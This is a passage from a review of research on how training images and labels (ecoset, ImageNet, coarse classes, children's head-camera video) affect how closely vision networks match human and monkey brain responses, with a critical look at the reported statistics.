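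Ecoset has more than 1.5 million images. Its categories include man, woman and child, with between 4,391 and 4,898 images each. Although most of ecoset comes from the ImageNet database, only 12.7% of its images also appear in the 2012 challenge set, and only 24% of its categories have a direct counterpart there.

### Two networks and two sets of brain scans

Mehrer and colleagues used two network designs. One was a 2014 revision of AlexNet, with seven layers besides the output. The other was vNet, a ten-layer network that they designed to resemble the ventral stream in the size of its receptive fields. A neuron's receptive field is the part of the visual scene to which it responds. Receptive fields get larger from one area of the ventral stream to the next, covering a tiny patch in V1 and much of an object near the end of the stream.

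The team matched the receptive field sizes in vNet's first eight layers to fMRI estimates from eight human visual areas, starting with V1. They assumed that each image spans 3 degrees of the visual field, about the width of two fingers at arm's length. The last two layers continue the trend. vNet is otherwise an ordinary convolutional network. It has 28 million weights, less than half as many as the original AlexNet.

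They report training ten copies of each design on ecoset and ten on ImageNet, each starting from different random weights. They weighted the errors during training to compensate for the unequal number of pictures per category.

They then compared each layer with the brain by RSA, without fitting, because fitting can hide differences between models. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues found in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well* that nine dissimilar networks all predicted activity in human IT well after training and fitting.

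The brain scans came from two earlier experiments:

| | Scene photographs | Objects on grey |
|---|---|---|
| People | 5 | 15 |
| Pictures | 1,200 | 92 |
| Presentations of each picture per person | 1 | 10 to 14 |
| Width in the visual field | 12 degrees | 2.9 degrees |
| Content | 312 with animate objects, 8 of them human | 24 human faces and bodies, 24 animal ones, 44 other things |

The comparison covered higher visual cortex, the object-selective areas towards the end of the ventral stream. For the behavioural comparison, the team used a study in which 16 people had arranged the same 92 objects on a computer screen, dragging similar ones close together. The distances between objects form a table of dissimilarities that RSA can treat in the same way as brain data.

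### The gains and their size

Training on ecoset improved the match to higher visual cortex for both networks and both sets of scans. It also improved the match to people's arrangements. The gains below are the largest reported for the final layers, in percentage points of explainable variance (the variance not due to noise). The last two columns give the ecoset-trained networks' highest scores as a share of the noise ceiling's lower bound.

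| Compared with | AlexNet, gain | vNet, gain | AlexNet, best layer | vNet, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, 1,200 scenes | 13 | 17 | about 100% | 98.3% |
| Brain, 92 objects | 12 | 9 | 54.8% | 59.3% |
| Similarity arrangements | 6.8 | 5.7 | 62.1% | 59.5% |

The gains and the best scores seem to be on different scales. The best scores are ratios of correlations, but the gains fit the paper's other figures only if they are differences between squared ratios. AlexNet's score of 54.8% on the 92 objects becomes 30% when squared. A gain of 12 points is then a rise from about 18% to 30%, close to the 70% relative increase that the team reports. Without squaring, the same improvement is from about 42% to 55% of the lower bound, and the improvement in AlexNet's match to the similarity arrangements is from about 56% to 62%. Mehrer and colleagues call the benefits modest, which seems fair.

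The scores for the scenes look much better than they are. AlexNet's seventh layer reached the lower bound of the noise ceiling, but the team warns that this bound was low, probably because only five people took part and each saw each photograph only once. If the lower bound were a correlation of 0.2 (an invented figure), a network that matched it would explain 4% of the total variance in a person's data, and a gain of 13 points would be about half a percent of the total. The low ceiling can't explain why ecoset did better than ImageNet, since both were compared with the same scans, but it makes the difference look bigger.

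The team tested significance by shuffling the labels "ecoset" and "ImageNet" among the trained networks and checking how often chance produced a gap as large as the real one. A small p-value therefore means that new copies of the network would probably show the same gap with the same volunteers and pictures, but it gives little evidence about whether the gap would appear with five other people.

The AlexNet tests are also reported inconsistently. The paper gives 252 possible ways to shuffle the labels, which is the number for comparing five networks with five, not ten with ten. With 252 arrangements, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.004, or 0.028 after correcting for seven layers, but the paper reports values below 0.01. One of these figures is probably wrong. This doesn't affect the vNet results, for which the team used 10,000 random shuffles.

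In some of AlexNet's early layers, networks trained on ImageNet matched higher visual cortex better than those trained on ecoset, though all of these layers matched it poorly. In the early visual areas, V1 to V3, neither dataset consistently produced the better match. This would be expected if the choice of categories mainly affects later layers, since edges and simple patterns are much the same in pictures of dogs and chairs.

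Mehrer and colleagues also compared their networks with the original AlexNet, VGG-19 and DenseNet-169, all pretrained on ImageNet. Comparing the best layer of each network, they found that vNet and the revised AlexNet, both trained on ecoset, matched the brain data better than all three pretrained models. However, they tested only one instance of each pretrained model, and their own work on starting weights is a reason not to read much into a single instance's exact score.

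### Equal numbers of categories and images

ImageNet has almost twice as many categories as ecoset, and ecoset has many more pictures of some things than of others. To check whether these differences explained the results, the team made trimmed versions of both collections. They kept all 565 ecoset categories and picked 565 ImageNet categories at random. They then paired the categories by size, largest with largest and so on down, and deleted pictures at random from the larger category in each pair.

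Ten copies of vNet trained on each trimmed collection gave much the same result. The copies trained on ecoset did better in layers seven to ten on both sets of scans, and in the later layers on the similarity arrangements. The number of categories and images therefore can't explain the advantage of vNet trained on ecoset.

Better classification doesn't seem to explain the closer match to the brain either. On the full collections, vNet was more accurate on ecoset (64.7% on validation images, according to Mehrer) than on ImageNet (59.3%). On the trimmed collections, it was less accurate on ecoset (61.8%) than on ImageNet (67.9%). Accuracies on different test images aren't strictly comparable, but the network trained on ecoset matched the brain better in both cases.

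### Animals, people and faces

To find out where the improvement came from, the team took each picture in turn and compared how much it differed from all the others in the network with how much it differed from them in the brain. Training on ecoset improved the match to the brain more for people and animals than for inanimate things, with both networks and both sets of scans. But people and animals make up 39% of ImageNet's categories and only 19% of ecoset's, so the networks trained on ImageNet had plenty of animals to learn from.

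Part of the reason could be that ecoset has categories for people. A quarter of the 92 objects were human faces or bodies, so that test rather favours ecoset. But the advantage for animate things also appeared with the 1,200 scene photographs, only 8 of which contained people.

The team also looked for units that respond more strongly to faces than to places, using 50 pictures of each. In the deepest layers, training on ecoset raised the share of such units from 9.3% to 12.2% in AlexNet and from 4.3% to 6.9% in vNet. Ecoset has no category for faces, so these units presumably developed because faces help identify a man, woman or child. The test is loose, however, because a unit that responds to heads of any kind, or to skin, would also pass if it responded less to places. The pictures also came from ecoset's test images, which may have favoured networks trained on ecoset.

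Across layers, the match to higher visual cortex correlated almost perfectly with the match to people's arrangements (0.996 for vNet and 0.987 for AlexNet). But later layers do better on both, so the two scores would rise together even if ecoset had made no difference.

### Relevant categories or broader labels

On the *Ecoset* page of Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, the team recommends the collection to anyone "tired of all the dogs in ImageNet". The dogs also make the experiment hard to interpret, because ecoset and ImageNet differ both in which things they contain and in how finely they divide them. A network trained on ImageNet has to separate 120 breeds, so it must learn features that distinguish a spaniel from a terrier, while a network trained on ecoset can treat them as the same thing. The trimmed collections don't remove this difference, because 565 ImageNet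 categories picked at random would still include about 68 breeds.

Some evidence already suggested that the level of the labels matters by itself. *Basic Level Categorization Facilitates Visual Object Recognition* (2015) grouped ImageNet's 1,000 categories into 308 basic-level ones, the largest being dogs, with 147,873 images. In *Learning Hierarchical Visual Representations in Deep Neural Networks Using Hierarchical Linguistic Labels*, Peterson, Soulos and colleagues (2018) used these groups to train an Inception-v3 network and compared it with a standard one trained on the original labels. They tested both against people's similarity ratings for all 7,140 pairs of 120 pictures. The network with basic-level labels explained 57% of the variance in the ratings, and the standard one 38%. The standard network also reached 57% after the team trained its last part further with basic-level labels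 added.

The basic-level network also separated natural things from artificial ones, although its labels did not include that distinction. The standard network showed no clear separation of this kind. The natural-artificial division resembles the one between animate and inanimate things, where ecoset's advantage was concentrated.

Peterson and colleagues caution that Inception-v3 may be unusually bad at predicting similarity without broader labels, because an earlier study scored about as high as their basic-level result with a different network trained only on the original labels. They also downloaded the standard network but trained the basic-level one themselves, so the labels may not have been the only difference. They compared the networks with ratings, not with brain activity. Still, changing the labels produced a larger gain on their similarity test than ecoset did on its own.

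Mehrer and colleagues suggest that ecoset's advantage may come from a better choice of categories as well as from basic-level labels. They also write that the results fit the idea that higher visual cortex partly reflects the distribution of categories in human language. The experiment offers little support for this stronger idea, because word frequency helped decide which categories ecoset included but was not used in training. For example, training gave "man" no extra weight over "winterberry" for being a more common word. In 2017 the team had planned to try training with realistic frequencies as a next step.

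Two further experiments could distinguish between the explanations. Many of ecoset's categories combine several ImageNet synonym sets (the dog category combines 38), so the team could train two networks on the same pictures, one with the original narrow labels and the other with ecoset's labels. They could also compare networks trained on two sets of basic-level categories, one of things people mention often and the other of things they rarely mention. If everyday relevance helps, the network trained on the frequently mentioned things should match the brain better.

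The benefit for behaviour may also depend on the test. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, a later study, found that ecoset-trained models matched human similarity judgements less closely than ImageNet-trained ones in most of its settings.

### Everyday categories, web photographs

Ecoset changes which objects a network learns about, but its pictures still come from the web, mostly through ImageNet's own database. The poses, image quality and order of training are therefore presumably no closer to a child's experience than they are in ImageNet.

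The brain data have a similar limitation. The 1,200 scene photographs came from the ImageNet database too, and the 92 objects were cut out and placed on a grey background. An experiment with such pictures could easily fail to show the benefits of learning from more natural views. Mehrer and colleagues state that ecoset doesn't reflect what infants or adults see from their own point of view, and recommend testing with more varied poses. In the thesis, Mehrer proposes choosing the categories more directly, by putting cameras on young children and labelling the objects in the video.

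## Controlled tests of whether training images change brain alignment (2022 to 2026)

Mehrer and colleagues found that networks trained on ecoset matched the brain somewhat better than networks trained on ImageNet. But the two collections have different labels as well as different pictures, and either difference could have caused the improvement. Several groups have since tried to separate these effects by changing the pictures and keeping the rest of the training the same, or by keeping the pictures and changing the labels. They all measure brain alignment, a score for how well a network's features match or predict brain responses to the same images.

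### One network, six training sets

Training a network without human labels, called self-supervised learning, is one way to test the effect of the pictures alone. Konkle and Alvarez (2022) did this in *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation*. In their method, a program makes five copies of each photograph, cropped, resized and recoloured at random, and the network turns each copy into a list of 128 numbers. Training pulls the five lists towards their average and pushes them away from the lists for the last 4,096 images the network processed. To do this well, the network has to detect what the copies share and ignore differences such as colour and framing.

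Training without labels reduced recognition accuracy but not brain alignment. When Konkle and Alvarez classified ImageNet photographs by finding each one's nearest neighbours in the network's features, the self-supervised networks got 37.3% right on average, compared with 58.8% for the same design trained with labels. In 56 of 60 comparisons with brain data, the self-supervised networks matched the data about as well as the label-trained ones or better.

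They then trained this design on six sets of images:

- ImageNet, as the baseline
- photographs of objects from another collection, OpenImages
- photographs of scenes
- close-up photographs of faces
- a mixture of objects, scenes and faces, the same size as ImageNet
- the same mixture with three times as many images

The brain data came from two fMRI experiments. In one, volunteers saw eight items, each turned to five angles. In the other, they saw 72 everyday inanimate objects. To score each network, the researchers used linear encoding to predict each voxel's response to new pictures from the network's features, then used RSA to compare the predicted patterns with the measured ones.

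Changing the training images made little difference. On average, the correlation moved by less than 0.044 from the ImageNet baseline, or about 5% to 7% of the noise ceilings in these experiments. AlexNet's gain from ecoset on 92 objects had been about twice as large. Individual differences ranged from a loss of 0.202 to a gain of 0.040. The one clear outlier was the network trained only on faces, which did much worse on the rotated items in the object-selective areas. But it did as well as the ImageNet network on the 72 inanimate objects in the most anterior of these areas.

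The fitting may hide some of the effect, as it did when Konkle and Alvarez compared training with and without labels. In ordinary RSA, the labelled network matched the anterior object areas better on the rotated items, but fitting removed the difference. Konkle and Alvarez also trained only one network per set of images, while Mehrer and colleagues had trained ten. The test pictures showed isolated objects, so they were unlikely to reveal any benefit of learning from scenes.

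None of the training sets closed the largest gap between the networks and the brain. On the 72 objects, the original self-supervised networks accounted for only 32% of the explainable variance in the anterior areas, compared with 94% on the rotated items.

Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024) seem to contradict this result. In *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation*, they compared 224 models in groups chosen to differ mainly in architecture, training task or visual diet (everything a model trains on). Diet had the largest and most consistent effect on how well the models predicted brain responses. Architecture and task made almost no difference when the other factors stayed the same.

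Both results can be right, because training images can matter more than architecture and task and still have a small effect. The size of the effect depends on how different the sets of training images are. If Konkle and Alvarez had left out the faces, training images would have looked even less important in their experiment. Comparisons of mostly ready-made models are also harder to control than comparisons of networks trained for the experiment, since the makers of ready-made models rarely change one thing at a time.

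### From one image per category to the full collection

Gokce and Schrimpf (2025), of the Swiss university EPFL, ran a much larger study, *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*. They trained more than 600 networks of their own, with various designs and sizes, mostly on ImageNet or ecoset. They used either a whole dataset or a random subset with 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 or 300 images per category. For three of these subset sizes, they repeated the training with different random seeds to check that the results didn't depend on chance.

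The brain data came from Brain-Score, a public set of tests for comparing models with primates. The tests for V1 and V2 use recordings from 205 neurons in monkeys that viewed texture images. Those for V4 and IT use 256 recording sites and 2,560 images of objects on random backgrounds. Gokce and Schrimpf scored the networks by linear encoding, fitting regression weights on 90% of the images and predicting the neural responses to the rest. They also tested whether the networks confused the same objects as primates in 240 images from Rajalingham and colleagues' experiment. A score of 1 is the best that the noise in each dataset allows.

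They then fitted a power law to the results. If $S$ is the alignment score and $X$ is the number of training images, the number of weights or the amount of computation, the shortfall from a perfect score is

$$1 - S = E + A X^{-\alpha}$$

The second term shrinks as $X$ grows, and $\alpha$ determines how fast. $E$ is the part of the shortfall that would remain however large $X$ became. With $C$ for training computation, in units of $10^{13}$ arithmetic operations, the fitted curves were

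$$S_{\text{neural}} = 0.48 - 0.55\,C^{-0.16} \qquad S_{\text{behaviour}} = 1 - 1.4\,C^{-0.06}$$

Putting some values into these formulas shows how differently the two scores grow:

| Operations in training | Neural alignment | Behavioural alignment |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{17}$ | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| $10^{19}$ | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| $10^{21}$ | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| no limit | 0.48 | 1.00 |

Each hundredfold increase in computation roughly halves the remaining distance to the neural limit, which is only 0.48. It reduces the distance to the behavioural limit, a perfect score, by only about a quarter. Behavioural alignment therefore keeps rising after neural alignment has almost stopped. The perfect score has little practical meaning, because even a score of 0.9 would take more than $10^{30}$ operations according to the formula. That is at least a hundred billion times as many as in the table's second row, and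 nobody can know whether the curve holds that far.

More images helped more than larger networks. Gokce and Schrimpf estimate that, for a computation budget $C$, the best number of images grows in proportion to $C^{0.7}$ and the best number of weights in proportion to $C^{0.3}$. With ten times the computation, that means about five times as many images and twice as many weights. Extra training improved alignment with behaviour most, followed by IT, V4, V2 and V1. Scores on the neural tests also levelled off for self-supervised training on ImageNet and for pretrained models such as CLIP that had learned from far larger collections.

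The choice between ImageNet and ecoset made little difference here. As the number of images grows, the fitted curves level off at 0.46 for ImageNet and 0.48 for ecoset. Both limits are extrapolated from training sets of no more than about 1.4 million images, so the gap of 0.02 is weak evidence that ecoset is better. The gap is in the same direction as Mehrer and colleagues' result but much smaller.

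More specialised collections did worse. Gokce and Schrimpf trained a small network on several other datasets and compared the results with the curves for ImageNet and ecoset. Results for the full ImageNet database were close to the curves, while those for Places365, a collection of scene photographs, were below them. Training on 1.2 million handwritten digits hardly improved alignment. Konkle and Alvarez had found almost no disadvantage for scene photographs, but they trained without labels. A network trained on Places365 learns to name kinds of places, so its lower score could come from the labels or from the pictures.

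### Eight sets of brain data

In *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) tested whether the plateau at 0.48 was peculiar to the monkey recordings in Brain-Score. They compared the same collection of networks with eight datasets. Three were electrode recordings from monkeys, and five were from humans: two fMRI, two electroencephalography (EEG) and one magnetoencephalography (MEG). EEG and MEG measure the electrical and magnetic signals of neural activity from outside the head. They track changes in activity much faster than fMRI but are worse at locating the source.

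Alignment levelled off on all eight as training images, weights or computation increased. The plateau was higher for fMRI and electrode recordings than for EEG and MEG. The curves also held for twelve models not used to fit them, some trained on as many as 2.2 billion images. Ordinary RSA showed the same trend less clearly.

Gokce and colleagues also varied the amount of brain data used to fit the weights that link a network's features to brain responses, which had the largest effect of anything they tested. For four of the datasets, the fitted curves rise to a perfect score as the number of brain responses increases. The curve for the largest monkey dataset levels off above 0.9, and the one for the Natural Scenes Dataset, a large fMRI collection, at about 0.8. These limits are extrapolations too. A network whose features contain the right information can still score poorly if there are too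 few brain responses to fit the weights well. The plateau of 0.48 in the earlier study therefore doesn't prove that ImageNet and ecoset networks lack half of what the monkey brain represents.

Gokce and colleagues also took a network trained on ImageNet and trained it further to predict brain responses. Its average alignment across the datasets rose only from 0.529 to 0.535, while its ImageNet accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. They had chosen gentle training settings because stronger ones tended to damage the network's alignment. Still, if training on brain data adds only 0.006, replacing one broad collection of photographs with another is unlikely to produce a large gain on these tests.

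*Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) suggests why so many networks get similar brain-alignment scores. Chen and Bonner looked for dimensions (patterns of variation across images) that recur in networks with different designs, tasks and training data. These shared dimensions best matched human fMRI data. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of its most widely shared dimensions hardly changed its similarity to the brain. If networks learn these few dimensions from almost any broad set of photographs, changing the set will mostly alter features that contribute little to the score.

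### Everyday photographs, satellite images and cells

The training sets compared so far mostly show things that people see. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), from Meta and the École Normale Supérieure, included much less familiar images. They trained three copies of DINOv3, Meta's self-supervised encoder, from scratch, one on everyday photographs, one on satellite images and one on microscope images of cells. Each copy had about 300 million weights and trained on 10 million images for the same number of steps. The everyday photographs came from public Instagram posts, street views and ImageNet.

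They compared the networks with fMRI responses from the eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset and MEG responses from four others. The team used three scores:

- The encoding score is the correlation between predicted and measured brain responses.
- The spatial score is high if early layers best predict areas near V1 and later layers best predict areas further away.
- The temporal score is high if early layers best predict the first responses to an image and later layers best predict the later ones.

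Training on each kind of image improved all three scores, so even a network trained only on images of cells learns something that helps predict how people respond to ordinary scenes. But networks trained on everyday photographs scored highest on all three. This advantage appeared in most brain regions, including V1.

Raugel and colleagues show the size of this advantage only in charts and report its significance as p < 0.001. They describe a Wilcoxon test across participants, but with one score for each of the eight people, the smallest two-sided p-value that test can produce is $2/2^8$, or about 0.008. The comparison must therefore have included many more data points, perhaps from successive stages of training, which provide little evidence about whether the result would hold for other people. For scale, the smallest and largest networks in their comparison of sizes differed in encoding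 score by 0.011 (0.096 and 0.107).

The team suggests that everyday photographs work better as training images because they resemble what brains have learned from. A simpler possible explanation is that the volunteers viewed everyday photographs in the scanner, a kind of image that two of the networks had not been trained on. Showing volunteers satellite images as well would help to separate the explanations. If the satellite-trained network best predicted the responses to them, the match between training and test images would be the more likely cause.

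The comparison is too coarse to show much about realism. Instagram posts are closer to human experience than microscope slides are, but people chose which photographs to share, which introduces the same bias that led Barbu and colleagues to build ObjectNet.

### The same pictures with fewer labels

Ecoset's advantage could also come from its broader labels. In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) tested labels far coarser than ecoset's. They trained networks on the same roughly one million ImageNet photographs and changed only the number of classes, from 2 to 64, with the usual 1,000 for comparison.

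They took most of their labels from an existing network such as CLIP. They ran every photograph through it and calculated the principal components of its features, which are the directions along which the photographs differ most. Splitting the photographs at the median of the first component gives two classes, adding a split on the second gives four, and adding a split on the third gives eight. A photograph above the median on the first and third components but below it on the second gets the code 101. In CLIP, the first component separates natural things from manufactured ones, and the second separates big cats from fruit on branches. They then trained a new network from scratch to predict the codes.

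Mehta and Bonner used ordinary RSA, without fitting, and chose each network's best layer using separate images. Networks trained with as few as eight classes matched the brain at least as well as networks trained with 1,000. This held for human fMRI responses to 907 photographs and for recordings from two monkeys' IT cortex. The human result also held for three newer architectures. Networks trained with labels based on raw pixel values matched the brain less well than untrained networks, so dividing the pictures into a few arbitrary groups is not enough to improve the match.

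The benefit was clearer for human similarity judgements. The researchers compared the networks with a model of 4.7 million decisions about which of three objects was the odd one out. The network with eight CLIP-based classes matched human judgements more closely than the 1,000-class network and every ready-made model in the comparison, including CLIP and DINOv3. Its pattern of similarities was closer to the human one for 82% of the 1,854 object concepts. Networks trained with coarse labels on 10,000 photographs also beat a 1,000-class network trained on the full million.

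Each of these labels has eight possible values, so it carries at most three bits of information about a photograph, but CLIP needed 400 million captioned images to learn the boundaries between the classes. Mehta and Bonner therefore also made eight classes by hand from three distinctions: natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor. A network trained on these handmade classes matched the human ventral stream as well as the 1,000-class network did and agreed better with similarity judgements, though it did slightly worse than the network trained on CLIP's classes.

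Networks trained on labels from WordNet, the word hierarchy behind ImageNet, needed more classes to align well. Their alignment rose with the number of classes, and they beat the 1,000-class baseline on similarity judgements with 10 or more classes, but on brain data only with 57. Alignment evidently depends on which distinctions the labels make as well as how many.

This is close to the experiment that would settle the question about ecoset, and it makes the labels a serious candidate explanation. Peterson and colleagues had already shown that basic-level labels could bring a network closer to human similarity ratings. Mehta and Bonner's results suggest a similar effect in brain data, with the photographs held fixed. But they tested nothing between 64 and 1,000 classes, and ecoset has 565. The same comparison has yet to be done with ecoset's own images.

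The advantage of coarse labels in brain alignment also depends on the metric. When Mehta and Bonner switched to linear encoding, models trained on eight classes scored close to those trained on 1,000, and models trained on 32 classes equalled them. Coarse labels were still sufficient, but the linear fitting removed most of their advantage.

A smaller experiment shows that a specific label can matter too. *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain* (2024) examines objects that look like animals, which people's higher visual areas tend to treat as animals. A network further trained to label these objects as animals correlated at 0.18 with activity in the front part of the ventral temporal cortex in 16 people. The correlation was 0.11 for a network further trained to label them as objects, and 0.08 for a standard ImageNet network. All three correlations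 are low, and the test favours a network trained to have the same bias as the brain.

Ecoset's advantage may also come from its categories for people. Mehrer and colleagues found more face-responsive units in networks trained on ecoset. But Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) found units selective for faces, scenes and words in a network trained only on ImageNet, which has no such categories. People appear in many ImageNet photographs, whatever the label. Few units were selective for bodies, so a benefit of ecoset's human categories may be easier to detect for bodies than for faces.

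### Sizes of the effects

The scores in this table are on different scales, so a larger number in one row doesn't necessarily mean a larger effect than in another.

| Study | What changed | Score | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mehrer and colleagues | ImageNet to ecoset, pictures and labels | RSA, human fMRI, 92 objects | about 42% to 55% of the noise ceiling (AlexNet) |
| Konkle and Alvarez | pictures only, no labels | RSA after fitting, human fMRI | under 0.044 on average; from −0.202 to +0.040 |
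| Gokce and Schrimpf | ImageNet to ecoset, pictures and labels | fitted limit of alignment, mainly monkey recordings | 0.46 to 0.48 |
| Raugel and colleagues | everyday, satellite or cell images, no labels | linear encoding, human fMRI and MEG | everyday images best; size only in charts |
| Mehta and Bonner | 1,000 classes to 8, same pictures | RSA, human fMRI and monkey recordings | equal or better |
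| Mehta and Bonner | 1,000 classes to 32, same pictures | linear encoding, human fMRI | equal |

Whether or not the alignment score involves fitting, networks trained on broad collections of everyday photographs match higher visual areas better than untrained networks do, and training on a few well-chosen classes gives as much alignment as training on 1,000. Good evidence also suggests that alignment falls when the training images are very narrow in range, such as faces alone, or very unlike everyday photographs, such as satellite images, but this evidence comes almost entirely from scores that involve fitting.

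Ecoset's advantage over ImageNet is less certain. It is modest in ordinary RSA and nearly disappears in linear encoding. The fitting in linear encoding might hide a real difference in the mix of features, or RSA might exaggerate a difference that matters little. Which is right depends on whether such scores can tell models apart at all. Even if the advantage is real, the experiments so far can't show that more realistic images caused it, because the labels changed too.

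## Training on what young children and newborn chicks see (2020 to 2026)

Ecoset's pictures came from the web. Since 2020, several groups have given networks realistic experience more directly, by training them on video from cameras worn on children's heads. One laboratory has also raised newborn chicks in chambers containing a single object and trained networks on a simulation of those chambers, so that the chicks and the networks learn from similar views.

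### Three children with cameras

Most of the early work used SAYCam, a collection of head-camera video from three children known as S, A and Y. They wore the cameras for an hour or two a week, starting at six to eight months old. Y stopped at two years, and the others at about two and a half. The collection has 472 hours of video: 194 from S, 141 from A and 137 from Y.

In *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child*, Orhan, Gupta and Lake (2020) trained a separate network on each child's recordings. They divided the video into episodes of 288 seconds and trained a small convolutional network to identify which episode each frame came from. This requires no manual labelling, because the recording time determines the episode. The reasoning is that a cup or a cat stays in view for longer than any particular angle or lighting, so a network that ignores fast changes should learn useful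 features. The network may also learn features of the background, since the room is often a good clue to the episode.

The team tested what the networks had learned by freezing them and training a final layer on labelled images. One test used frames from S's video showing 26 kinds of things. The other used Toybox, a set of videos of 360 objects of 12 kinds, such as cups, ducks and trucks, turning and moving in front of a camera. The episode method beat two contrastive methods trained on the same video, and in some conditions it beat a network trained on ImageNet.

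Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, which can make such tests far too easy. Orhan and colleagues therefore also kept only some of S's frames, and tested the networks on toys that were not used to train the final layer. The networks still did reasonably well. Those trained on A or Y also worked on frames from S. But both tests use images of the sort of thing a toddler sees, which favours networks trained on toddlers' video.

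### One child's video against ImageNet

Orhan and Lake (2023) ran a much broader comparison in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*. They mainly used vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and learn from the data how to combine information across them. These networks have less built-in structure than convolutional networks. The best training method was DINO, the forerunner of DINOv2 and DINOv3. DINO gives two networks differently cropped and recoloured copies of the same frame and trains one to match the other's output.

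They trained the same transformer on different collections and tested it on nine tasks. These included naming the objects in ImageNet and ecoset, recognising places, marking out objects pixel by pixel, and the 17 sets of altered pictures that Geirhos and colleagues had used to compare models with people. For most tasks they trained only a final layer on labelled examples. The scores below are averages over the nine tasks, as a percentage of the score of the transformer trained on all of ImageNet:

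| Training data | Relative score |
|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 100% |
| Kinetics, 200 hours | 74.5% |
| SAYCam, all three children | 70.2% |
| SAYCam, child S | 69.7% |
| One-tenth of ImageNet | 69.7% |
| SAYCam, child A | 66.5% |
| Ego4D, 200 hours | 65.6% |
| SAYCam, child Y | 64.5% |
| No training | 18.6% |

The network trained on S's video therefore scored, on average, about 70% as high as the one trained on the full ImageNet. This figure is a ratio of scores, not the percentage of objects named correctly. It varied widely between tasks, and the reported standard error of 8.4 points across nine tasks implies a standard deviation of about 25 points. Some tasks use ImageNet photographs or altered versions of them, which helps the ImageNet network, while another uses labelled frames from S's video.

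Orhan and Lake sampled the video at five frames per second, so 194 hours came to about 3.5 million frames. Those frames were about as useful for training as one-tenth of ImageNet, or 128,000 photographs, which is one photograph for every 27 frames. This is expected because a child who sits in a high chair for one minute records 300 frames of much the same kitchen.

Two other video collections served as controls for the amount of video: Ego4D, which was also recorded with head cameras but by adults, and Kinetics, which consists of short YouTube clips of people doing varied activities. The network trained on S's video did slightly better than one trained on 200 hours of Ego4D and slightly worse than one trained on 200 hours of Kinetics. The networks trained on the other two children's video did about as well as the Ego4D one. The comparison used only one network per collection, so gaps of four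 or five points may be partly chance. These tasks gave little sign that a child's viewpoint is better for training than an adult's, and the more varied YouTube clips did at least as well as either. Orhan and Lake note that their broad tests could miss finer differences.

The SAYCam networks, trained on children's video, were worse than the full ImageNet network at separating objects from their backgrounds, and relied more on backgrounds and surface details. This showed both on CORe50, one of the nine tasks, and in maps of which image patches influenced the networks most. CORe50 shows 50 household objects turning and moving in front of 11 backgrounds. The final layer learns the objects in front of six backgrounds and is tested on the other five. Because every object appears in front of every background, a network that responds only to the background would score about 2%, the same as guessing.

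The same weakness appeared in networks trained on small parts of ImageNet. Orhan and Lake suggest that a network may need training images of objects against many different backgrounds before it learns to ignore the background. A child's home offers few backgrounds, but a child can carry a cup to another room, which a network can't do with a recording.

They also trained networks to complete pictures from the top half. A network trained on S usually continued an object's colour, texture and rough outline, but was poor at details such as a dog's legs. The network trained on all of ImageNet did better.

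These results probably underestimate what vision alone can teach, because the three children's recordings together cover only about 40 days of waking life. The cameras were also worse than eyes, with low resolution and a lot of motion blur. But DINO's recoloured and cropped copies gave the network variety that no child gets in that form. The training method is also biologically implausible, and nobody knows which of these differences matters most.

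### The same few cups

Ramirez, Clerkin and colleagues (2025), in *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets*, measured how often babies see the same individual objects. They used head-camera video of 87 mealtimes from 14 infants aged 7 to 11 months. People marked every bottle, bowl, cup, spoon, chair, table, door and window in 11,549 images and recorded which individual object each one was.

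On average, the most frequently seen object in a category accounted for 48% of an infant's views of that category, and the top three accounted for 78%. The top object's share ranged from 29% for chairs to 75% for tables. Ramirez and colleagues compare this with an older diary study in which most of a one-year-old's experience of "ducks" came from a toy mallard, a soap dish and a Donald Duck sweet dispenser.

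The images of a favourite cup still vary a lot, however, because the baby sees it upright, upside down, in the sink and half hidden by a hand. When the team measured how similar the images in each category were, they found clusters of very similar images with connections between the clusters, a structure they call "lumpy".

To test whether seeing some individuals much more often than others helps learning, researchers built small artificial training sets from rendered 3D objects and photographs of animals' faces. Some sets were "lumpy", with many views of a few individuals and fewer views of the rest, while others were uniform, with about the same number of views of each. All the sets had the same total number of images. The researchers trained three networks to recognize the categories from labeled images, then tested them on new individuals. Over 62 training runs, networks trained on the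 lumpy sets scored an estimated 3.8 points higher.

That is a small gain, but uniform sets are usually expected to do better. The result doesn't contradict the finding that more varied web images make networks more robust, because the training sets here had only 1,500 or 3,600 images, and nobody has shown that the advantage lasts with millions. The experiment also used no images from the infants. Ramirez and colleagues say they can't yet separate the effect of seeing a few objects often from the effect of seeing them in varied ways.

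### Slow scenes first

What babies see also changes with age, as Indiana University's *ModelVsBaby* describes from head-camera recordings. In the first months, the view changes slowly and often contains faces, ceilings and other large, stable things. Once infants can sit, reach and crawl, their views change faster and contain more objects close up.

In *Curriculum Learning with Infant Egocentric Videos*, Sheybani, Hansaria and colleagues (2023) tested whether this order matters. They used about 40 hours of video from each of three age groups: 2 to 4 months, 6 to 8 months and 10 to 12 months. They trained copies of a transformer to fill in hidden parts of 16-frame clips, in three stages of equal length, one for each age group. Some copies trained on the age groups from youngest to oldest and others in reverse, so only the order differed.

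The team then tested the features on videos of human actions and on Toybox, where the task was to identify how an object was moving. After three stages of training, the natural order gave the best results, a random mixture of ages came second, and the reverse order gave the worst. One possible explanation is that training in reverse finishes on slow scenes of ceilings, which may leave a network badly prepared for a test about hands moving things. That can't explain the results of a separate comparison after the first stage, in which networks trained only on the youngest infants beat those trained only on the oldest infants or on adults.

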